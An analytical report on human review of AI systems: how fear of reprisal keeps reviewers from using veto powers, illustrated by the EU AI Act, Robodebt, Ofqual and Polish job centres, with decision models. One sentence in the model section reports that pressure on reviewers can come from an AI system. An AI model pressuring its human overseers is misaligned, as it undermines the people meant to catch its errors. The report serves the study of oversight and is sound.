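# Whether human review of AI systems is a real safeguard when the reviewer can be punished for saying no

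## What a human reviewer of an AI system is meant to guarantee

In human review of an AI system, a person checks what the system produces and can accept or refuse it. Insurers, armed forces, public agencies and AI companies all use some form of it. It is a common safeguard, meant to let a person catch a machine's mistakes before they cause harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people across many fields now regard such oversight as a critical, and perhaps the final, safeguard against the risks of AI.

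A reviewer's job is to check an AI system's output, or its release to the public, and to accept or refuse it. An override is a decision that goes against the system's output. Some reviewers also have a veto right, the formal authority to stop an output, an action or a release. A reviewer without one can object, but a superior may ignore the objection.

### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

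In everyday speech, a system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve an output before it takes effect, or can stop it. Specialists often say a person is *in* the loop only if nothing happens without that person's approval, and *on* the loop if the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. After-the-fact review starts once the output has taken effect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises how Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, draws this distinction. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor and halt an engagement. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

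| | Health insurance | Weapons | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Software recommends refusing to pay for an operation; the refusal goes out only if a doctor signs it | A missile flies to a target that an operator has selected | A company publishes a model only after a safety reviewer approves |
| On the loop | Software settles claims by itself; a supervisor watches and can halt it | A defensive gun fires on incoming rockets; an operator can stop it | A model reaches users in stages; a monitoring team can pause the rollout |
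| After the fact | An auditor samples last month's refusals and reopens the wrong ones | Investigators examine a strike that killed civilians | Reviewers study incidents and can order the model's withdrawal |

Approval in advance is not necessarily the strongest of these. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares two European laws on this point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally calls for a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for effective oversight, which the paper reads as a role on the loop. The paper argues that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better, because the human must be able to make a difference, not merely be present.

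### The claim in exact form

The safety claim behind all this is short. Harm passes only if the system errs and the reviewer fails to stop the error. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system makes a harmful error, and *f* the share of those errors that the reviewer fails to stop. Then

harm rate = *e* × *f*

If an AI system errs in 2 per cent of cases and its reviewer lets through one error in ten, the system does harm in 0.2 per cent of cases.

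The value of *f* in the formula is easy to get wrong because it measures how the reviewer does on cases where the system has erred, and the system's own suggestion can make those cases harder. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification in front of them. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were also affected. The error rate of a radiologist working alone is therefore the wrong number to use for *f*.

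The formula also leaves out some harms. Some occur before anyone reviews the output. The EDPS notes that if a system picks out the wrong people for arrest and search, an officer who later releases them has not undone the arrest. Reviewers also add errors of their own, since they can override correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a tougher standard than whether a person took part.

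### Not noticing, lacking the power, not using it

A reviewer can fail to stop an error in quite different ways, and the remedies differ as well. The reviewer may not notice the error. Or the reviewer notices it but lacks the power to act. Or the reviewer notices, has the power, and does not use it. Write *d* for the share of errors the reviewer detects, *a* for the share of detected errors that the reviewer has authority and means to stop, and *u* for the share of those in which the reviewer uses that power. Then

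*f* = 1 − (*d* × *a* × *u*)

Because the terms multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system errs in 2 per cent of cases, and its reviewer detects 90 per cent of the errors and has full power to stop them. If the reviewer always uses that power, the harm rate is 0.2 per cent. If the reviewer uses it only half the time, the rate is 1.1 per cent. Training that raised detection to 99 per cent would then lower the rate only to about 1.0 per cent.

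Most research on human review concerns *d*. The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Showing reviewers the machine's reasons does not reliably prevent this. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations with brief, easily read explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

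A reviewer who sees the problem may still have no way to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. By the EDPS's account, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sometimes the interface has no usable stop control, or a decision takes effect before anyone can read it. Gaube and colleagues worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, because these create an illusion of control.

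It is harder to notice when reviewers have the power to override a system but don't use it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally required to validate the notices, and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

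Robodebt also shows that the categories overlap. An employee who never opened the file did not notice the error, but the targets gave that employee a reason not to look. Poland's job centres show a different overlap. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers had the authority to change the result. Some local managers discouraged changes and others prohibited them, because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Advisers under a prohibition had lost the power to override the algorithm, while those who were only discouraged still had it but risked their manager's disapproval if they used it.

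An outside observer can't tell from an approval alone why the reviewer said yes. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could mean that the tool is very good, that officers don't check its recommendations, or that they check, disagree and keep quiet.

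### When refusing has a price

Reviewers with the power to say no leave it unused for many reasons. They may think that the system knows better, or sincerely share their employer's priorities. This report is about reviewers who don't say no because they expect to be punished for it.

A reprisal is any harm that someone does to a reviewer because of a decision, such as dismissal, a poor rating, a reassignment or a public attack. Political pressure is a reprisal, or the threat of one, by people who hold or seek public office or by officials acting for them. A reviewer is independent if no one with a stake in a particular outcome can reward or punish the reviewer for the decision. By this definition, a doctor who reviews refusals for the insurer that pays her salary is not independent, even if nobody has ever pressured her. Even a fully independent reviewer can still suffer from automation bias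 or lack the right to veto.

### Who relies on the claim

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". Its examples include the two European laws and the exception handling in an Indian court's judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most explicit of these commitments. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it is a rule about design: the provider, the organisation that builds the system, must make effective oversight by people possible. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* sets out, those people must be able to

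- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The Act gives those staff no specific job protection for using that authority. Adding a token reviewer does not exempt a deployer from these duties. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission put out for consultation in 2026, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person who reviews its output before the decision cannot in fact overturn that output.

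*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into concrete questions for employers who screen applicants with language models, such as whether a recruiter can correct a ranking outside a set of predefined exceptions and how the employer logs each override. Auditors can use such a log to check the review, but managers can also use it to see who overrides most.

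None of this applies yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the new law moved the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, to 2 August 2028. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 itself if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well.

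The United States makes the same promise about weapons, with less legal backing. On 30 April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." The hearing followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI* reports that Hegseth gave no direct answer when Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether there would always be a human in the loop.

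His statement describes a practice that existing policy does not guarantee will last. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service describes as a flexible standard that does not amount to manual control. US policy also does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. A draft defence bill that the same Senate committee finished in June 2026 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that operators be able to supervise such systems and intervene or terminate.

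Human review also depends on what the reviewer has time to do. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. That is about one target every 86 seconds, though many people share the work. This pace mainly affects whether reviewers notice errors. Hegseth's assurance holds only if they are also willing to act on what they notice.

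### The condition about fear

In its September 2025 report, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: operators need a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that operators can exercise this agency only "if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation for overriding the system. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so an institution that fails to meet this item does not by that alone break a rule.

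The EDPS's statement about fear is plausible, but it is offered as a principle, without any measurement of fear. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a single frightened reviewer who refuses anyway would refute it. A weaker, testable version is that reviewers refuse unsafe cases less often as the expected penalty for refusing rises. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same training, screen, formal powers and unsafe cases, but expose only one group to reprisal. If the EDPS is right, that group will approve more of the unsafe cases. If both groups refuse equally often, fear is not the weak point, and the effort should go into helping reviewers notice errors and giving them the means to stop those errors.

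## Why review and veto rights are not the same as freedom to refuse

A reviewer who expects to lose her job for refusing still understands the case and has a working stop button. Anyone who checks only for knowledge and formal power will count her as an effective safeguard. The EDPS took its four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), and the original definitions make it easier to say what she lacks.

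### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably, they argue, only with all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and some action that would reduce it;
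- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a ranking and report the fault to the provider.

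Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In the earlier formula, epistemic access mostly determines how many errors the reviewer detects (*d*), and causal power mostly determines how many of those she could stop (*a*). Self-control and intentions mostly determine whether she uses her power (*u*), though an exhausted reviewer will also miss errors.

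### Where fear of reprisal fits

In the insurer example, the software has recommended refusing to pay for an operation. The doctor can see that it has misread the patient's records, and she can reverse the recommendation. But she also knows that the company did not renew the contract of the last doctor who often reversed the software's recommendations.

The doctor has epistemic access. She also has causal power, because Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even when it is unattractive and exclude only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. The patient still gets the operation even if the doctor loses her contract for reversing the refusal. If her managers routinely restored the refusals she reversed, she would have only a pseudo-option, however willing she was to risk her contract.

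It is harder to rule out that the doctor lacks self-control. The doctor fits none of the standard examples of losing it, which are severe lack of sleep, drugs, a seizure, and work so dull that nobody could stay focused. But self-control also requires that a person be free in some relevant sense, and one could argue that a threatened person is not. The EDPS leans towards this view. It replaces self-control with "agency" and treats an operator's fear of the consequences of an override as a lack of perceived agency.

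The remaining possibility is that the reviewer lacks fitting intentions, which can happen when interests conflict. The doctor's interest in keeping her job conflicts with the patient's interest in the operation.

The choice between these two headings affects who takes the blame. The doctor is fully responsible for the refusal she signs if fear only gives her a conflicting interest, but not if it destroys her self-control. If she is fully responsible, the insurer that frightened her can use her signature to blame her. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Sterz and colleagues, however, allow for shared responsibility, so the insurer is also responsible if it knew of the risk and could have prevented it.

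Ordinary reprisals, such as a bad rating or a lost contract, are better classed as a problem of fitting intentions than of self-control, because the doctor can still refuse, and some people in her position do. Only a threat that almost nobody could withstand comes close to removing self-control. The word "intentions" can wrongly suggest a flaw in the doctor's character. She may want to help the patient as much as ever, but her employer has given her a reason to act against that wish, and the remedy has to deal with that reason. The EDPS suggests cultivating the right mindset through clear roles, ethical training and a culture of accountability, though ethical training will not change who decides on her contract.

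Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including exhaustion, time pressure and conflicts between two roles held by one person. The list, which they do not present as complete, omits reprisal. The nearest entry is accountability, the obligation to explain one's conduct. They expect accountability to make reviewers more attentive, but warn that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overrides they doubt they could justify.

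They also find that the EU's AI Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, because the law concerns actions more than motives. A deployer could therefore train a reviewer, give her full authority and still leave her afraid to use it. But Article 26 also requires that overseers have "support", which a court might interpret to include protection from reprisal.

More recent work puts more weight on the workplace. Gaube and colleagues argue that the capacity to intervene requires willingness as well as authority and skill, and that whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on the economic and reputational losses it would cause. They also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. The EDPS also points to stable contracts, fair wages and enough time for review. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of Poland's job centres, sorts the influences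 on frontline staff into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected these influences. None of this work measures how much fear alone affects reviewers' decisions.

### Advice, authority and veto

Organisations describe very different powers as "human review". The table compares four arrangements, assuming in each case that the reviewer is competent.

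| Arrangement | What the reviewer can do | Who can undo it | Which failure remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review with advice only | Report faults and recommend changes | Whoever takes the decision, simply by ignoring the advice | Good advice has no effect |
| Authority to change the output | Correct or replace the result in a single case | A manager who restores the result or restricts changes | The reviewer may not dare to use the authority, and the system repeats the error in the next case |
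| Veto | Stop an output, an action or a release | Nobody while the veto stands, but an employer can replace the reviewer and ask the successor | Refusing can cost the reviewer her post |
| Veto whose user cannot be punished for it | The same | Only a body with no stake in the result, such as an appeal court | The reviewer misses errors, or refuses when the system was right |

Advice-only review can be inadequate in law as well as in practice. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the limits on automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement". The consultation also states that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

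An ordinary veto and a protected one look the same on an organisation chart and give the reviewer the same formal power under the release procedure. To tell them apart, one has to know who renews the reviewer's contract, who writes her appraisal, and what happened to the last person who refused.

An organisation that cannot punish a reviewer for a justified refusal may also find it hard to deal with one who refuses everything. The arrangement in the last row of the table therefore needs a route of appeal that does not lead back to the manager who wanted the approval.

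### Ofqual: advisers without power

Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change its grading algorithm for GCSEs and A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at about 16 and 18. The algorithm adjusted grades according to each school's past performance, and pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds lost out disproportionately. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

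The EDPS presents this as a lack of human agency. Under the definitions Sterz and colleagues use, it is more precisely a lack of causal power. The distinction matters for the remedy because protection from reprisal helps only people who have the power to intervene. Ofqual could have guaranteed every adviser a job for life without giving any of them the means to stop a wrong grade.

An adviser without a veto can still persuade, and can go public if persuasion fails. A non-disclosure agreement weakens the second option, because the expert can see the algorithm only if she agrees to keep quiet about it. An organisation can thus give a reviewer more knowledge of the algorithm while removing her only leverage. The EDPS does not record what the advisory group recommended, so it is uncertain whether a veto would have changed the grades.

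### Poland: a power that advisers rarely used

Advisers in Poland's job centres had the power that Ofqual's advisers lacked. The profiling tool used 24 questions about each unemployed person. Eight answers came from the job centre's records, and an adviser filled in the rest during an interview. The software then scored the answers and assigned one of three profiles. About a third of people got the profile for the least "employment potential", which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

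*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 report by Poland's labour ministry which found that advisers changed the computer's choice in only 0.58 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, gives a similar early figure of just under 1 per cent. Other published figures are higher, but still below 4 per cent.

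The same ministry report found that 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed a profile at least once. Since about half of them knew how to do it and had been able to, the low rate of changes is unlikely to have come mainly from ignorance or from a ban in every office.

The procedure was one reason advisers were reluctant to change a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, but not for accepting the computer's choice. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the time a justification took and partly to the chance that the ministry would inspect it. Sterz and colleagues describe this deterrent under accountability.

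Another reason was workload, as each adviser had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics, and most interviews in 2015 took no more than four. At that speed an adviser might skip some questions and would have little basis for disagreeing with the result.

AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In this account, fear is a real but secondary cause. No published figure separates the effects of the two, and they reinforce each other, because an adviser with five minutes per person can't build a case that would protect her if a supervisor objected.

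The evidence that some managers went further and prohibited changes is weaker. The EDPS reports this, but the AlgorithmWatch article it cites for the Polish case describes fear of supervisors and no prohibition. The article says that practice varied with the culture of the local office. In many offices the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment.

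The override rate also understates how often advisers disagreed with the tool. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that they worked around it without openly correcting it. This was easy in the interview because the unemployed person could not see the permitted answers or which one the adviser had ticked, so the adviser could influence the profile through the choice of answer. To the ministry, a profile steered this way looked like one the adviser had accepted.

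This hidden discretion did not always help the unemployed. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, and one way advisers dealt with that was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. The official power to override could also work against them. The ministry's training material told advisers they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers given, which invited them to use it against people they suspected of gaming the test. A higher override rate would therefore not by itself have meant better protection.

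In the government's own evaluation, 80 per cent of local job centres thought the system should change, but the pressure that ended it came from outside institutions. Campaigners went to court to get the scoring rules published, the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled against the scheme on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the scheme used. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

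### Reviewers with nothing to fear

Evidence suggests that protecting reviewers from punishment would not be enough to make them reliable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) challenges the assumption that people can do the job at all. As Sterz and colleagues report, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly restrict fully automated decisions and stress human discretion. Yet there was little evidence that people and algorithms together reliably decide better than either alone. People both trust wrong outputs and override right ones, and training and confidence scores help only inconsistently. Requiring human review may therefore do harm by making a poor algorithm look acceptable. Green argues that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on that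 oversight.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants made predictions after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, which they could adjust. Keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm, but the resulting predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the large errors, they tended to make smaller changes.

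A safeguard should have the opposite effect. Deference to machines can't fully explain the pattern, because it held whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or another source. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the trade-off probably depends on the setting, including how reliable the tool is. But participants in an experiment don't risk their jobs by disagreeing with a recommendation, and neither did the radiologists and clinicians in the experiments described earlier, whose accuracy dropped when the AI was wrong.

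Research since Green's article has not removed the difficulty. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues drew on studies from 2024 and 2025 to report that overseers still fail to detect wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and introduce their own errors and biases. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They also suggest that real-time review may not be feasible when several AI systems act together.

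Some of this inattention is rational when a system is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues describe how a long run without bad consequences then produces "learned carelessness", so a more reliable system can have a less watchful reviewer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed to a related problem in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

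Even clearly independent reviewers can fail to question a system if they lack the information to do so. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have used EPV-R, a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police officers began using it routinely before judges did. Judges don't depend on the tool's supplier or the police for their jobs. Yet according to the EDPS, both judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some cases users followed the tool without critical evaluation. Doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. Its providers relied on them to catch its mistakes, but many had too little time or understood the system too poorly to challenge it with confidence.

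Human review can still catch errors, as it did in some studies that Sterz and colleagues cite, and some ways of organising the work seem to help. When people have to think about a case before making the final decision, the system's suggestion influences them less, although they also like the system less. In another method, the system proposes a set of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate than letting the person choose any answer. But the gain came from narrowing the reviewer's discretion, which is awkward for anyone who wants reviewers to be freer, because a person who must choose from the set cannot reject all of it.

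Protecting a reviewer from reprisal prevents more harm when she notices more of the system's errors. Suppose a system errs in 2 per cent of cases, and its reviewer has full authority to overrule it but, out of fear, does so for only half the errors she notices. If she notices 90 per cent of them, removing the fear cuts the harm rate from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent. If she notices only 10 per cent, it cuts the rate from 1.9 to 1.8 per cent.

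That calculation assumes that protection doesn't change how closely she looks, but it may. A reviewer who knows she will never dare to refuse has little reason to look closely, so protection could lead her to notice more. But a reviewer who never has to answer for a decision may look less closely, if Sterz and colleagues are right that accountability keeps people attentive. Requiring her to explain her approvals as well as her refusals, to someone who gains nothing from either, would keep the benefits of both protection and accountability. In Poland, the adviser had to give a reason only when disagreeing with the software.

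## How the fear of reprisal changes a reviewer's decision

A reviewer is seldom certain that a system has erred, so she has to decide how strong her suspicion must be before she refuses. If she could lose her job for refusing, her suspicion will have to be stronger before she does. The model below quantifies this effect. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real workplace, and different numbers would give different counts.

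### The point at which she refuses

Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a case is unsafe. If she approves an unsafe case, somebody comes to harm, and she gives that result a weight of *M*. If she blocks a safe case, she causes needless delay or expense, with a weight of *F*. Blocking also exposes her to reprisal. The expected harm to her from refusing, *R*, is the chance of a reprisal multiplied by its severity, in the same units as *M* and *F*. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a dismissal that she weighs at 40 gives *R* = 4. The reprisal usually comes from an employer or an official, though the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that pressure can also come from an AI system.

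On average, approving costs her *pM*, and blocking costs her (1 − *p*)*F* + *R*. She blocks when approving would cost more, which works out as

*p* > (*F* + *R*) / (*M* + *F*)

When *R* is as large as *M*, the right-hand side equals 1, and no evidence can make her refuse. *M* is the weight she gives the harm, which may be much smaller than the actual harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists "overriding carries no career cost" as one condition for real authority, which here means *R* = 0.

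The formula adapts one from *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), which models how people take advice from an algorithm. In the main version, a person who departs from the advice faces an extra penalty only if the departure turns out to be a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every departure, right or wrong, and note that people may then follow advice they know to be wrong. They think this version may be less realistic for the doctors and judges they have in mind. But it fits a reviewer whose employer wants approvals and resents every refusal, including the correct ones.

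### A thousand cases

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, of which 50 are unsafe, with *M* = 10 and *F* = 1. She can't see directly which are unsafe; she sees only a score that sums up the evidence. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for safe cases and 2 for unsafe ones. The two distributions overlap, so some unsafe cases look harmless.

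She combines the score *s* with her knowledge that 5 per cent of cases are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is unsafe are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (50/950) × *e*^(2*s* − 2)

For each value of *R*, the reviewer blocks cases that score above a certain threshold. Without fear, the threshold is about 1.3. At *R* = 9 it is about 3.6, and very few cases score that high. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a reviewer with better evidence, whose unsafe cases have an average score of 3.

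| *R* | She blocks when *p* exceeds | Unsafe cases approved, of 50 | Safe cases blocked, of 950 | Unsafe cases approved with better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 12 | 89 | 5 |
| 4 | 45% | 32 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 91% | 47 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The 12 unsafe cases in the top row get through because they look safe, so protecting the reviewer from reprisal would not stop them. Any increase above those 12 is due to fear. At *R* = 9 the reviewer approves 35 unsafe cases that she would otherwise have blocked. These are suppressed refusals, cases that a reviewer privately judges unsafe but officially approves. In terms of the earlier formula, she still detects about three quarters of the errors, but the share of detected errors on which she uses her power (*u*) drops from 100 per cent to 7 per cent.

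Better evidence helps a great deal at *R* = 0 and still saves 17 cases at *R* = 9, but it saves none at *R* = 10. An organisation that buys its reviewers better tools may therefore get no benefit if it doesn't look at what happens to those who refuse.

To a manager who counts delays, the effect of fear looks like an improvement. As *R* rises from 0 to 4, the number of safe cases blocked drops from 89 to 8, and each blocked case is a real nuisance to somebody. The same change produces 20 more unsafe approvals, but these may take years to come to light.

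In the model, fear does not change the reviewer's estimate of *p*. But a person who badly wants to approve a case may persuade herself that it is safe. The harm would be the same, but she would no longer know that she had suppressed anything.

### Why bother to look?

So far the evidence has been free. In practice the reviewer has to read the file, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows how this alone can lead a sensible person to accept worse advice. A person gains γ from a correct decision, loses β from a wrong one, and spends effort λ on working out the answer alone. If P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, the person accepts the AI's answer when

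P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

The human may thus be the better judge and still rationally defer, because the improvement isn't worth the work.

Fear further weakens a reviewer's reason to look. A reviewer who never looked would approve everything, because only 5 per cent of cases are unsafe, which is below her 9 per cent threshold for saying no. The 50 unsafe approvals would give her a loss of 50 × 10 = 500. When *R* = 0, looking cuts that loss to about 213, a reduction of 0.29 per case. Once she counts the reprisals she risks, the reduction is only about 0.06 per case at *R* = 4 and almost nothing at *R* = 9.

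Now suppose the effort of reading a case carefully counts as a loss of 0.1 to her. With no fear of reprisal, she reads the files. At *R* = 4, she stops reading and approves everything, so all 50 unsafe cases go through instead of 32. A moderate threat then has the same effect as an overwhelming one. Anyone watching her would probably mistake this for automation bias and send her for training.

*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions. The bonus could compensate reviewers for the extra effort, but it probably wouldn't remove their fear of reprisal. A reviewer can earn it by studying a case herself and still approve the case out of fear, especially if the person who pays the bonus also decides on her contract.

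### A second reviewer

One remedy is to add a second reviewer. Suppose both reviewers see every case, either can block it, and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. At *R* = 0, each misses about a quarter of the unsafe cases, so both miss about one in sixteen, and only 3 of the 50 get through. But together they block 169 safe cases, compared with 89 for a single reviewer.

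A second reviewer adds much less protection if both reviewers fear the same employer. About 21 of the 50 unsafe cases pass at *R* = 4, 45 at *R* = 9, and all 50 at *R* = 10. At *R* = 10, all 50 would still pass if the employer hired ten more reviewers on the same terms, but adding one colleague with nothing to fear would reduce the number to 12.

The result also depends on how many reviewers must object to stop a case. If both must, about 22 unsafe cases pass even at *R* = 0, which is worse than with one reviewer. Fear adds to the problem because a reviewer who objects alone risks reprisal without stopping the case, so each may wait for the other to object.

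*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) describes a similar trap, in which one powerful person may commit crimes against several others, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is large relative to what he gains from the crime, each victim is more willing to report if the others are likely to. This need to coordinate can make the reports almost worthless as evidence, and crime becomes more likely. One remedy the paper proposes is to reduce the abuser's punishment. The parallel is loose, because reviewers are not victims and can usually point to documents, but it suggests that a rule requiring several objectors will benefit a manager who wants no objections.

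### Threats that nobody has to carry out

*R* depends on what the reviewer expects to happen if she refuses, so a threat can work even if the employer never carries it out. If dismissal again has a severity of 40, *R* = 4 means a 10 per cent chance of dismissal after a refusal. The reviewer refuses about 26 of the 1,000 cases, which would lead to two or three dismissals if the employer replaced her each time with an identical reviewer. At *R* = 9 the chance is 22.5 per cent, but she refuses only about three cases, so the expected number of dismissals is below one. At *R* = 10 she refuses none, so the expected number is zero. An employer with no record of punishing reviewers may therefore have reviewers who feel safe or reviewers who are too afraid to refuse.

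In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model a group that wants a favour from an official and can offer a bribe, threaten punishment (such as violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign), or do both. The group must pay the bribe whenever the official gives in, but it spends resources on punishment only when the official refuses. When threats are possible, the group offers smaller bribes, and groups with less to gain also find it worthwhile to apply pressure.

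Their most vivid case is from Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. A death threat is far more severe than a bad appraisal, and the mayors gave up their posts instead of making a particular decision. But as the model would predict, far fewer threats were carried out than obeyed.

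In *The Federalist 79* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that a legislature should not be able to cut a judge's pay, because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Some state constitutions had promised judges "permanent" salaries, but those promises had proved too vague to stop legislatures from evading them. The proposed US constitution was more definite, stating that a judge's pay "shall not be diminished" while the judge remains in office.

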